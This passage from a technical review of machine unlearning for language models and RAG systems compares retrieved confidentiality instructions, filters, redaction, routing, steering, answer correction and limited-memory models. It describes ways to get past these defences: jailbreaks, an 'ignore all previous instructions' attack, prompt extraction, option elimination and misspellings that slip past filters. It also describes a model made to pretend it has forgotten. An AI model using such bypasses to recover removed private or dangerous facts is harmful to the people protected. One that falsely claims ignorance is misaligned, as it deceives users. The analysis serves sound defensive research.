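2. The best that any unlearning method can achieve is a model that never trained on the forbidden material.
3. Concepts are built from simpler facts that permitted concepts also need. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, and a big striped cat is a tiger. A developer who unlearns "tiger" has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras.
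4. A capable language model can apply a definition that appears for the first time in its prompt. This is called in-context learning.
5. A user can therefore describe the missing concept in terms of what is left, and the model will reason with it as if it had never been removed.

In symbols, if M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the forbidden material, then M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂) for a suitable prompt. They call this ununlearning. They conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough to control content, and that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They concede that filters have limits too.

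The argument is sound within limits, but the paper includes no experiments, and the argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than others. It depends mostly on the third premise, which is plausible for chemistry, where a dangerous recipe follows from general principles. Even there, the user has to know enough to write the prompt, so unlearning might still stop people who don't.

A novelist's birthplace is different because it doesn't follow from what the words "novelist" and "town" mean. The prompt has to name the town, unless other known facts imply it, as the minibus timetable and email did for the ADDRESS. A user who names the town in the prompt hasn't learned it from the model. Shumailov and colleagues exclude unlearning for privacy from their argument, which is consistent with this.

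With retrieval, the software writes part of the prompt, so a user who doesn't know the town can get it if any document in the store contains it. The user needs no skill and doesn't have to supply a definition. For a single fact like the BIRTHPLACE, ununlearning in a RAG system is mostly due to a failure to clean the store, which the operator can prevent. For dangerous abilities, ununlearning remains a problem even when the store is clean.

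### Letting the model use what it has unlearned

A user can supply information that was removed from the system. Shumailov and colleagues treat this as a loophole, but other researchers want to protect it. For example, a user might upload a published biography and ask for a summary. The company has a duty to remove the birthplace from its own system, but it may have no reason to stop the user from working with a book the user supplied.

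Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found that unlearning often breaks a model's ability to use the forgotten information when it is supplied in the prompt. They applied six unlearning methods to models trained on TOFU, then asked about the forgotten authors in prompts that included a passage containing the answer. On Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by 15.5% to 100% compared with the model before unlearning. RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference reduced it almost to zero. In one example, the RMU model repeated a single syllable even though the prompt contained the answer.

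This follows from the losses. RMU scrambles the activations for text on the forgotten topic, including the passage. An attentive user can also tell from the gibberish which subjects have been removed. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards adjusted answers instead of penalising the old ones, best preserved the ability to use the passage, but was less effective than RMU or NPO at stopping the model from answering without it.

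The remedy is a third term in the loss:

J(θ) = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C.

In this version, L_f is the model's ordinary loss on the forget set, which is why it has a minus sign. C is the KL divergence between the unlearned model and the original when both are given the question and the passage. Training now penalises the model for recalling the answer unaided and for failing to use it when the passage provides it. Adding C to three of the methods raised the average score with a passage from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Scores without the passage changed by only 2–3 percentage points on average.

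Chen and colleagues want the opposite, so after ordinary unlearning they add reinforcement learning in a simulated environment with search tools. On questions about the target, the model earns one point for a refusal or an uninformative reply, loses half a point for risky tool use that exposes nothing, and loses two points for giving the answer. After this training, the NPO model with tools scored 47.5 on the forget set instead of 68.6. Its score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. Because refusals earn the top reward, the method trains the model's weights to suppress the knowledge.

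The two aims suit different requests. For dangerous content, a model that won't look up or repeat the material is useful, particularly if other people will run it with tools its developer can't control. The method of Peng and colleagues suits the BIRTHPLACE better, because it lets the store determine what the system can say about the novelist, and the operator can inspect and edit the store. But one overlooked copy of the biographical note is enough to bring the answer back.

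### What AUBench can show

Lin and colleagues introduce AUBench in the same paper as the losses above. The benchmark tests unlearned models with a memory and a search tool attached. It uses the TOFU setting in which the model should forget ten authors, with 200 questions about them and 3,800 about the others. The memory runs on Mem0, one of the systems in BEMULA, and the search tool covers a fixed set of local web pages.

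Answers receive a token-level F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Each cell below gives the percentage for the forgotten authors and then for the others.

| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – |
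| Gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, no unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

The first column gives reason for caution in choosing a method from a published ranking, because the same method can affect two models very differently. KL-regularised ascent hardly affected Llama, but on Qwen it removed more than half of the score for both the forgotten authors and everyone else. On questions about birthplace and origins, it lowered Llama's score from 48.8 to 48.5 and Qwen's from 42.0 to 10.6.

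In the row for KL on Qwen, the forget-set score rises from 16.8 to 30.1 with memory and to 36.9 in the full agent. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores access to the target knowledge. But a caption in their paper says that the memory and the web pages contain no record of the forgotten authors. If so, retrieval couldn't have supplied the missing facts.

The caption contradicts the paper's description of the data on this point. The description lists 200 entity records and 4,000 fact records in the web snapshot, which is every author and every fact in TOFU. The scores fit the caption better. Across the six unlearned models, memory raised the average score by about 22 points for the retained authors and by only about 4 for the forgotten ones. A store that covered everyone equally should have helped with both groups, unless unlearning had damaged the models' ability to use passages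 about the forgotten authors, which Peng and colleagues found can happen.

If the caption is right, the rise has at least two other possible explanations. Records about other authors may have shown the model what a typical answer looks like, and F1 gives credit for familiar phrasing even when the facts are wrong. In one example from the paper, an answer about a different author scored 16.9%. The records may also have helped the model produce facts still in its weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the right key words in a prompt can bring back answers that a model had supposedly unlearned.

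Search results explain almost none of the final score of 36.9, whichever account of the store is correct, because the KL version of Qwen called the search tool for only 0.5% of the forget-set questions. The low scores elsewhere in the table are not good evidence of forgetting either. The Qwen models with search but no memory returned an empty answer to between 24.5% and 58% of the questions about forgotten authors.

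A reference model, fine-tuned without data on the ten authors and connected to the same memory and tools, would distinguish between these explanations. The benchmark's design includes such a model, but the published results don't. The results still show that testing the weights alone doesn't predict how the whole system will behave. Among the three Qwen models, the KL version had the lowest forget-set score alone and the highest in the full agent. This doesn't establish that the agent recovered a forgotten fact from the memory store.

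### Cleaning the store and the weights together

If the operator removes a fact from only the store or only the model's weights, it may return from the other. Suppose the operator has deleted a biographical note from the store, but the weights still contain the person's birthplace. A user asks about it, the model answers from its weights, and the software saves the conversation, which puts the birthplace back in the store. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow and proposes a joint method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), to prevent it.

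SBU begins with the store. It puts the target records on a block list so that no search can return them, follows the links from those records to their summaries and other derived copies, and deletes the records with their vectors. Only then does it train the model, with the loss

L = L(D_r; θ) + λ_F T² E_{D_f}[D_KL(p_θ ‖ p_random)].

Here p_random is the output of an untrained network with random weights, and T is a temperature that smooths both distributions. Unlike gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from the right answer, this loss makes the model's predictions more like those of the untrained network.

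The paper's formula removes everything computed from a target record, but the software, as described, keeps items that other records also support. This gap could let a summary based on the biographical note and three book reviews survive with the birthplace still in it. *AfterDeleteBench* showed that a surviving summary of this kind readily reveals a deleted fact. It is safer to delete the summary and write a new one from the reviews.

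The researchers tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. In a demonstration, they stored some medical questions and answers, queried them and then deleted them. The share of searches that found the deleted material fell from 100% to 0%. In the main experiment, the forget set was 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Accuracy on them fell from 89.3% to 73.0%, while accuracy on unseen test questions was 92.5%. Cleaning only the memory left accuracy on the forget set at 85.7%, and changing only the weights left it at 74.3%, so most of the drop came from changing the weights.

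A medical model, like a doctor, can answer exam questions it has never seen from general knowledge, so a score of 73.0% doesn't show that nearly three quarters of the knowledge is still there. Before any unlearning, the same model answered 78.4% of MedQA questions without its memory and 91.0% of unseen test questions with it. A system that had never held the 100 questions would probably score somewhere in that range. SBU's 73.0% is below it, so unlearning has made the model worse at these questions than if it had never held them.

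That may be acceptable when the aim is secrecy, but it is a flaw when the aim is forgetting, because anyone who compared the two accuracies could identify the removed questions. A fact that can't be worked out from general knowledge, such as the BIRTHPLACE, would be a better test. *Agentic Unlearning* reports no results on such facts.

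## Hiding the fact with retrieved instructions

A company that rents a model through an interface can't retrain it, so it can't remove the BIRTHPLACE from the weights. It does control the prompt, and the behavioural unlearning method of Wang and colleagues adds a confidentiality instruction to the prompt through the retrieval store. They proposed the method in 2024, revised the paper in October 2025, and call it RAG-based unlearning, though the paper's subtitle, "Keep Secret or Forget Knowledge", leaves open whether the method hides knowledge or removes it.

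### How the scheme works

The operator keeps the ordinary documents, BK (benign knowledge), and adds a second set of entries, UK (unlearned knowledge), to the same store. For N topics C₁ to C_N that the system should stop discussing, the best UK is the one that maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ Verify( A( G(Cᵢ), Γ(G(Cᵢ); UK ∪ BK); θ ) ).

From the inside out, G generates a question about the topic, and Γ searches both sets of entries for relevant text. A, the model with weights θ, answers with that text in its prompt. Verify then checks whether the answer passes as forgetting. The operator can change only UK, not θ.

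The formula has no term for answers on other topics. A UK that made the model refuse every question would get a perfect score, even though the paper's definition of unlearning requires those answers to stay the same.

Wang and colleagues don't solve this problem directly. An operator with a closed model can't compute gradients, and an instruction tuned to one model might fail on another. Instead, they have language models write the entries. Each entry joins two pieces of text end to end:

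k = P + Q.

P, the retrieval component, is text about the target, which makes the search find the entry. Q, the constraint component, is the instruction. (One passage in the paper has the letters the wrong way round.) The procedure is as follows:

1. **Write Q.** Ask a second model, GPT-4o in the paper, for a short confidentiality requirement covering the target.
2. **Test Q.** Give the model that has to keep quiet a question about the target, together with Q. If the answer still concerns the target, return to step 1. One attempt is usually enough. After a set number of failures, the software keeps the last Q even though it didn't work.
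3. **Write P.** If the target is a text from the training data, use that text word for word, on the assumption that nothing resembles it more closely. If the target is a topic, ask the model that has to keep quiet to describe it from M different aspects. The default is five.
4. **Join them.** Attach the same Q to each of the M descriptions and add the results to the store.

A fixed template then puts the user's question and any retrieved entry into one prompt. The template includes an instruction to base the answer on the entry if there is one, and otherwise to answer directly.

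Suppose the novelist is Nora Vale and she was born in Eastmere. One of the five entries might read:

> Nora Vale was born in Eastmere, a small harbour town where her parents kept a bookshop. Her birthplace and childhood often come up in interviews.
>
> The assistant must not reveal or hint at where Nora Vale was born, including by describing the town or its region. This instruction has the highest priority.

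The first paragraph is P and the second is Q. The model wrote P from its knowledge of Vale, which includes the town of birth, so the procedure has put the birthplace back into the store that the operator had just cleaned.

An operator could write P by hand as a list of likely questions that don't name Eastmere, such as "Where was Nora Vale born?" and "What is her home town?" This would probably catch direct questions but might miss "Which writers come from Eastmere?", which shares almost no words with the entry.

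The BIRTHPLACE is also narrower than the paper's targets, which are whole topics such as Harry Potter. The system may retrieve the same entry for a question about Vale's latest novel, and the model must then follow Q while still discussing the novel.

### What the experiments found

For the main test, Wang and colleagues picked 100 topics from Wikipedia, checked that each model knew them, and had five questions written about each topic. GPT-4o served as the search engine and also judged success by comparing answers from before and after the entries went into the store. In the first version of the paper, the scheme succeeded on every question with GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-2-7b-chat. In the revised version, the success rate is 99.2% for GPT-4o and 99.8% for Llama.

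In a second test, on memorised texts, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 2,000 questions and answers from Natural Questions, then gave it the opening of each text to see whether it would produce the rest. The table shows the first version's results for Llama alongside those of three other methods. In-context unlearning puts altered examples in the prompt, and μ-unlearning uses two small models to shift the model's output probabilities. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, on which Llama scored 35.3 before unlearning.

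| Method | Success on topics | Success on memorised texts | MMLU after unlearning topics | Time to unlearn five topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 32.4% | 74.6% | 26.9 | 4,752 s |
| In-context unlearning | 9.6% | 21.7% | 35.4 | 11 s |
| μ-unlearning | 39.0% | 64.1% | 32.2 | 3,177 s |
| Retrieved instructions | 100% | 100% | 35.4 | 63 s |

The comparison on topics is unfair to the other methods. They need examples of what to forget but received only five question-answer pairs per topic, whereas Q can name the topic. The MMLU score is also weak evidence, because exam questions on unrelated subjects rarely retrieve an entry. Questions close to the target, such as ones about Vale's novels, would be a harder test. The method does have a speed advantage, because a RAG system searches its store anyway and the method mainly adds a longer prompt.

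The revised paper tests each half of the entry separately on Llama. These figures average the results for topics and memorised texts:

| Entry | Search found it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Q alone | 19.4% | 22.5% |
| P + Q | 99.3% | 99.1% |

With P alone, the model receives a passage about the target and no reason to withhold it, while with Q alone, the instruction rarely reaches the prompt. In the second row, success was about three percentage points higher than the rate at which the search found the instruction, so the judge must have accepted some answers that no instruction had influenced. The 5.2% in the first row also suggests this. An error of a few points matters little for a result of 99.1%, but it is too large for the last percentage point to be meaningful.

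Few RAG systems use GPT-4o as their search engine. Contriever, an ordinary embedding model, found the right entry for 97.6% of the questions. Self-RAG, in which the model decides when to search, found it for 98.2%. The missed questions didn't name the topic. The model answers missed questions as usual, so with Contriever about one question in forty would get a normal answer. In RAG-Flow, an off-the-shelf RAG program, the search found the entry 96.2% of the time, and overall success was 95.3%, or 93.6% when an agent used the program.

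Wang and colleagues also tested the scheme on dangerous content. They fine-tuned Llama to answer questions on 25 topics such as murder and cybercrime, after which it gave harmful answers 91.2% of the time. Retrieved instructions reduced this rate to 0.8%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 43.2%.

Deliberate attacks worked better, but three well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, still left the success rate on GPT-4o above 87%. Some attacks worked because a very long prompt kept the search from finding the entry, and others because the jailbreak contradicted Q.

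The revised paper adds an attacker who knows how the scheme works. The attacker tells Llama to ignore all previous instructions, quotes whatever part of the hidden text they know, and asks for everything about the topic. The scheme succeeded about 82% of the time when the attacker knew none of the hidden text, 67% when they knew 40% of it, and 21% when they knew all of it.

Wang and colleagues reply that such attackers are unlikely in practice because providers restrict access to the store, and they suggest screening incoming prompts as a further defence. This reply is weak for two reasons. The scheme's 82% success rate is against an attacker who has learned nothing, so a blunt command defeats it almost one time in five. And an attacker doesn't need access to the store, because the software pastes the entry into the prompt, and users can sometimes get a model to repeat its prompt. Wang and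 colleagues raise this risk themselves as an objection to in-context unlearning.

### Later tests

GPT-4o and Llama 2 are now old models, and there appears to be no published test of the scheme on a frontier model from 2026. The closest published test is in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), which compares the scheme with the paper's own rival method, GUARD-IT. The comparison used TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On a forgetting score from 0 to 1, the scheme got between 0.00 and 0.09 in every configuration, while GUARD-IT got at least 0.53.

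These results are consistent with the 99% because they measure something different. The forgetting score combines four measures of how readily the model produces the true answer, including the probability it gives to a reworded version. A model can refuse to answer and still give the true answer a high probability. The score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component pulls it down sharply.

Another, simpler problem is that the model may ignore an instruction to refuse, as it probably did much of the time in one of their controls. The control used GUARD-IT's own detector to spot questions about forgotten authors, then added a refusal instruction to the prompt. The forgetting score was only 0.13 and 0.14 on the two sets of authors. Turani and colleagues explain that refusal withholds an answer without changing its probability. But the model's answers scored 0.80 and 0.72 on ROUGE-L, which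 measures overlap with the true answer, and real refusals would score far lower.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with Zephyr-7B in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*. Prompting the model to avoid certain information lowered its accuracy on hazardous questions only from 49.5% to 43.1%, and its MMLU score fell further, from 54.6% to 44.3%. Small models seem to be poor at withholding information when prompted to do so.

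Larger and newer models follow instructions better, which should help the scheme, but defences against hidden commands could hurt it. Attackers can hide commands in documents that a RAG system will retrieve, so developers try to train models to treat retrieved text as information and ignore any orders in it. A model with good defences might also ignore Q, because Q is an order in retrieved text. Whenever the search returns an entry, the operator could have the software move Q into the system prompt, which is reserved for the operator's own instructions, but that version would need its own tests.

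### What the scheme leaves behind

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model keeps its knowledge of the target and call this a limitation.

The limitation is easy to exploit for the BIRTHPLACE. If the company rents a commercial model, anyone can open an account with the same provider and ask that model where Vale was born. Even the company's own service may bypass retrieval. Some systems skip the search when the model seems able to answer without it, so they would skip it for the facts that the scheme is meant to hide.

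A worse problem affects memorised texts, because for these P is the sensitive text itself. The paper's example is a fictional woman's street address and email address, followed by a request to keep them secret. An operator who treated the ADDRESS this way would add the employee's address to the store of a system whose model had never learned it. Each question about her would then put the address into a prompt, which would be logged and sent to any outside company that runs the model.

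For a text that the model has only weakly memorized, the entry could even increase the risk of disclosure. The model might not have been able to reproduce the text without the entry, which places the text in its context with only Q to prevent disclosure.

Wang and colleagues again propose access control. This may keep outsiders from reading the entries, but it doesn't satisfy an erasure request, because the operator can still read them. Writing P without the sensitive details is better, provided the search still finds it.

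GPT-4o, acting as the judge, received the target, the question and the answers before and after unlearning, and had to decide whether the second answer achieved the goal of forgetting. In the paper's example of GPT-4o's instructions, the answer after unlearning is an apology and a claim not to know. A refusal therefore counts as forgetting, as it does under Wang and colleagues' definition.

The 99% is best read as how often the system withheld the information from someone who asked one ordinary question. That is useful to a publisher who doesn't want a chatbot to retell a novel, or to an operator who has to block different topics in different countries.

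An operator can also word Q to avoid a telltale refusal. In a small demonstration with the image generator DALL·E 3, Wang and colleagues rewrote Q so that the model would pretend to have forgotten "tomato" and "kola", and the resulting pictures contained neither. The same wording might work for text, but users would then get a false statement that the system lacks the information.

### Stopping the answer somewhere else

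An operator can also block the answer at other points between the store and the user.

**Permission filters** act during the search. Each chunk lists the people or groups allowed to read it, and the software leaves out any chunk the user isn't allowed to see. If payroll has to keep the staff file, this is the best way to hide the address from everyone else. The model never receives the chunk, so no prompt can make it reveal the address.

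The filter also has to cover derived copies. A cached answer written for a payroll clerk must not go to the next person who asks. The software has to search with the rights of the person asking, because a service account that can read everything makes the filter useless. The full address stays in the store, and filtering documents does not affect the birthplace stored in the model's weights.

**Redaction** acts on the retrieved text before the model reads it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Erase Private Knowledge from Multi-Documents for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a system for this called Eraser4RAG. It first breaks the retrieved documents into triples such as (Nora Vale, born in, Eastmere) and joins them into one graph, so that it can also see facts that follow from several documents together. The organisation responsible for the data marks the private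 triples. A model with 770 million parameters then rewrites each document without them. Its training reward is

R = r_pub · exp(−p · r_pri),

where r_pub and r_pri are the shares of public and private triples that survive the rewriting. The penalty p rises from 20 to 40 during training. At p = 20, leaving in a tenth of the private triples cuts the reward by about 86%.

On test documents from four question-answering datasets, 11–15% of the private triples survived, along with 44–48% of the public ones. Despite the loss of about half the public triples, accuracy on permitted questions fell only from 42.9% to 38.7% on one dataset and from 66.6% to 66.4% on another. The software that counts triples probably misses many that the rewriter has reworded, so it may also miss some surviving private facts.

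In a set of cases chosen because other documents could reveal the private fact, the remaining text still connected 21–33% of the private pairs. The minibus timetable and the email about the employee's front door are connections of this kind.

When the researchers asked directly about private facts, the system answered 37.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.4% when GPT-4o rewrote the documents one at a time. Some of those answers may not have come from the documents, because the facts were from Wikipedia and Llama-3-8B, which wrote the answers, had probably learned many of them in training. Redaction should therefore work better for the ADDRESS than for the BIRTHPLACE, which the model is more likely to have learned.

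The original documents also stay in the store. An operator could instead run the rewriter once over the whole store, save only the new versions and delete the originals. That would permanently remove the facts the rewriter catches.

**Routing** sends suspicious questions to a different model. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CBD*, designed a version for models that the operator can access only through an interface. It uses two copies of a small model that never trained on the forget set. The operator trains one copy, the probe, to behave differently from the other only on questions about the target. The more the two copies disagree about a question, the higher its score s(x). If s(x) exceeds a threshold, the untouched copy answers; otherwise, the main model does.

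On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell to 25.7%, close to guessing, with an MMLU score of 52.7%. The user may get a less informed answer, without a refusal that would draw attention to the subject. But the small model may have learned Vale's birthplace during its own training, and the probe was trained on the data that the operator wants gone. The researchers describe the method as reducing exposure rather than erasing knowledge. Like the scheme of retrieved instructions, it assumes that nobody can reach the main model directly.

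**Steering** needs more access to the model, because it changes the activations while the model answers. GUARD-IT groups the forget set into clusters by topic and records the average activations for each. When a question's embedding is close enough to a cluster, it rotates the model's activations away from that topic. Otherwise the model runs normally.

In a test on the 1-billion-parameter model, this detector caught 86% of plain questions about the forgotten authors and 74% of the same questions inside jailbreak prompts, so about a quarter of the jailbreak questions reached the unmodified model. It also reacted to 1% of unrelated questions. Turani and colleagues point out that deleting the stored vectors restores the original model, and that the vectors need protection because they come from the forget set.

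**Correction** checks the answer before the user sees it. Kim and colleagues' system, CURE, begins by letting the model write a draft. It then searches a list of forbidden facts, using the question and the draft together as the query. A small add-on to the model compares the draft with the facts it found, and reports a leak if

σ(z_leak − z_no leak) > τ,

where the two z values are the model's scores for "leak" and "no leak", σ turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. If there is a leak, the model rewrites the draft. Otherwise the draft goes out unchanged.

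Searching with the draft helps catch indirect questions. "Where did the author of *The Salt Stairs* grow up?" doesn't mention Vale, so a search on the question alone may miss her entry, but a search on a draft that begins "Nora Vale grew up in Eastmere" will find it. On indirect questions about TOFU authors, compared with the original Llama-3.1-8B, CURE cut leakage by 69.2%, so almost a third remained. RMU, which scrambles activations in training, cut leakage by 6.7%, and ECO, which corrupts the prompts that a classifier flags, cut it by 11.2%.

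The system took 1.32 times as long to answer. The operator can add new targets without retraining by extending the list. But the add-on attaches to the model's weights, so this version doesn't work with a closed model.

CURE's corrections can be false and inconsistent, and the leakage figures don't measure either fault. In one example, an author's father is a civil engineer, but CURE changed his job to artist when the question was direct and to chef when it was indirect. Inventing a birthplace for a real novelist replaces a privacy problem with an accuracy problem, and contradictory answers would make an attentive user suspicious.

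The second fault appears in the results on WMDP's biology questions. Zephyr-7B's accuracy dropped from 62.5% to 0.08%, although 97.4% of its answers were still among the options offered. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so the system must be detecting the correct answer and avoiding it. Someone could probably find that answer by asking repeatedly and crossing out each option the system picks.

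**Output filters** are a simpler version of the same check. The software compares the finished answer with a list of forbidden words or passages and blocks the answer if it finds a match. A filter works with any model and catches the fact whether it came from the store or the weights. But a filter that looks for "Eastmere" misses a description of the town and an answer with the letters spaced out. It also blocks a harmless answer about hotels there, unless the novelist's name must appear as well.

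Language models can do the checking instead. Ren and colleagues describe ALU, in which one model call writes an answer, a second produces several redacted versions, a third scores them and a fourth combines the best. ALU needs no access to the weights, but each answer takes several calls. Turani and colleagues note that in earlier work on the TOFU benchmark, output filtering did as well as fine-tuning when the test covered only generated answers, though such filters wouldn't pass the benchmark's comparison with a model that never learned the facts.

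For the BIRTHPLACE in a closed model, checking the draft is a better main defence than a retrieved instruction, because it doesn't depend on the question naming the novelist or on the model obeying an order. The check should withhold the town and not make up another. An instruction can still help as a first layer, if the operator keeps the town's name out of it. None of these methods removes the fact from everywhere it was:

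| Method | Where the target remains | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved instruction | The weights, and often the entry itself | Questions the search misses; override commands; direct access to the model |
| Permission filter | The store, in full; the weights, if the model learned it | An account with wider rights; a cache without the filter |
| Redaction of retrieved text | The original documents; the weights, if the model learned it | Facts the rewriter misses; deductions from several documents |
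| Routing (CBD) | The main model's weights; possibly traces in the probe | Questions that score below the threshold; direct access to the main model |
| Steering (GUARD-IT) | The weights; vectors made from the forget set | Questions the detector misses; removal of the vectors |
| Correction (CURE) | The weights; the list of forbidden facts | Some indirect questions; working through the options by elimination |
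| Output filter | Wherever it was before; usually the filter's own list | Rewording, translation or unusual spelling |

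## Training models to leave facts in the store

A developer training a new model could try to keep the BIRTHPLACE out of the weights by teaching the model to look facts up in a store. If that worked, deleting the record would remove the birthplace from the whole system, as it does for the ADDRESS.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models this way in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They later changed "Large" to "Limited", so the models are now usually called Limited Memory Language Models, or LMLMs.

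### How an LMLM learns to look things up

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, so it picks up birth dates along with grammar. Zhao and colleagues keep general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, because it helps with other texts. They put his exact birth date, the town where he was born and his mother's name in a database, since these details help with very little else.

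The first step is to mark such facts in the training text. GPT-4o annotated a small sample of passages with lookups of the form (entity, relation) → value. Because it was given each passage whole, some of its lookups relied on later words that wouldn't yet be available to a model generating text from left to right. To filter these out, the researchers discarded the lookups whose entity or relation was hardest for a deliberately undertrained model to predict. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate about three billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million records.

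An annotated sentence contains the value twice. With braces in place of the special markers, one reads:

> Napoleon was born on {Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.

The training loss counts some parts of this text and skips others:

| Part of the text | Counts in the loss? | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Ordinary language |
| Opening marker, "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | Yes | When to look something up and how to phrase the query |
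| The date inside the braces | No | Nothing directly |
| The date after the braces | Yes | To copy the value it has just read |

If V is the set of positions taken up by returned values and closing markers, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_{t ∉ V} log p_θ(x_t | x_<t),

which is the usual loss with the terms in V left out. The model can predict the second date by copying, so it has little reason to memorise it. But this protection is only as good as the annotation. If the annotating model overlooks a sentence that gives Nora Vale's birthplace, the LMLM learns "Eastmere" like any other word.

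When the finished model is about to state a fact, it generates the opening marker, an entity and a relation. The software embeds this query and finds the closest record in the database. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.6, it inserts the record's value and the model continues writing. Otherwise it inserts "unknown", a result that never appeared in training. To remove Nora Vale's birthplace, the operator deletes the record (Nora Vale, Birthplace) → Eastmere.

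### What stays in the weights

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer design from the same group, drops the written query. When the model generates the marker for a fact, the software uses the model's activations at that point as a search vector and retrieves the nearest entry. In training, a second loss pulls this vector towards the vector of a question that has the fact as its answer. Facts no longer have to fit the entity–relation–value form, so the database can hold phrases from any web page. The largest database has about 2.2 billion entries.

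Both papers measure the models' factual knowledge with the database switched off, and both include an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same Wikipedia text.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| LMLM (382 million parameters), database on | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary model | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Co-LMLM (360 million parameters), database on | 34.2 | 47.4 |
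| Co-LMLM, database off | 18.7 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary model | 10.0 | 46.3 |

FactScore is the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx consists of sentences with the last word missing. In the LMLM paper, a model gets a sentence right if the missing word is among the first five words it writes.

The models' scores drop sharply with the database off, which shows that they rely on it. Both teams cite the drop as evidence that the facts are no longer in the weights, but whether the weights hold fewer facts than usual depends on the comparison with the ordinary model, where the evidence is mixed. On FactScore, the LMLM without its database does almost as well as the ordinary model, and Co-LMLM does better. On T-REx, they are 13.5 and 19 points worse, respectively. Training therefore seems to have kept some facts out of the weights but not all, and Zhao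 and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains. Part of the remaining score must be guesswork, because a sentence such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ..." has only a few likely endings.

Zhao and colleagues also tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. They taught an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to use lookups, trained it on the authors with the masked loss, and then deleted the records for 5% of them. The benchmark's statistical test found no significant difference from a model that had never trained on those authors, and the model did as well as before on everything else. These results are good, but the conditions were easy because GPT-4o had annotated the whole dataset, so the mask can't have missed many facts. With 200 questions, the test can also detect only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more.

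The experiment suggests that masking could be useful for existing models. A company fine-tuning a model on its own documents could mask the facts in them, so that the model learns the company's writing style but not facts such as an employee's home address.

Annotating the training text costs money, and every written lookup adds tokens to both training and use. The method's effect on general ability is hard to judge because neither model tested had much of it. On five tests of language understanding, the 382-million-parameter LMLM averaged 37.8% and the ordinary model 37.7%, while random guessing scores 30.7%.

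### Deleting one fact at a time

Switching off the whole database doesn't show what happens when an operator deletes one record and leaves the rest. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested this on the released 382-million-parameter LMLM. They asked about each fact under three conditions, which would also work for an ordinary RAG system:

- FULL: the store is intact and retrieval is on.
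- DEL-ON: the fact is deleted and retrieval is on.
- DEL-OFF: the fact is deleted and retrieval is off.

Let f = (s, r, o) be a fact with subject s, relation r and object o, and let Y(f, c) be the model's answer under condition c. The notation 1[...] means 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Parametric leakage is

L(f) = 1[Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o],

and retrieval-mediated correctness is

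R(f) = 1[Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o].

L counts correct answers the model gives without retrieval. R counts those it gives only with retrieval on, even though the record is gone.

One of their examples is the record United States → Capital → Washington, D.C. With the store intact, the model looks up the capital and answers correctly. The researchers then delete the record, together with any that state the same fact under another listed name for the country or the relation. When the model sends the same query again, it retrieves the nearest surviving record, Government of United States → Seat of Government → Washington, D.C., and still answers "Washington, D.C." If the model can't give that answer with retrieval off, L = 0 because the weights haven't leaked the fact, and R = 1 because anyone who asks can still get it through retrieval.

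If the nearest surviving record is instead United States → Largest City → New York City, the model answers "New York City". L and R are then both 0, so the deletion has worked by these measures, but the user gets a false answer with no sign that anything is missing.

The audit covered 13 databases. One was the released LMLM database, and Raeesi and Roed built the other twelve, in four versions for each of three subjects (countries, politicians and sports). They tested 2,038 facts with six styles of prompt each, which makes 12,228 deletions.

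| Database | What it contains | Correct with store intact | L + R after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM | Facts from Wikipedia | 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | Each fact once | 33% | 3.7% |
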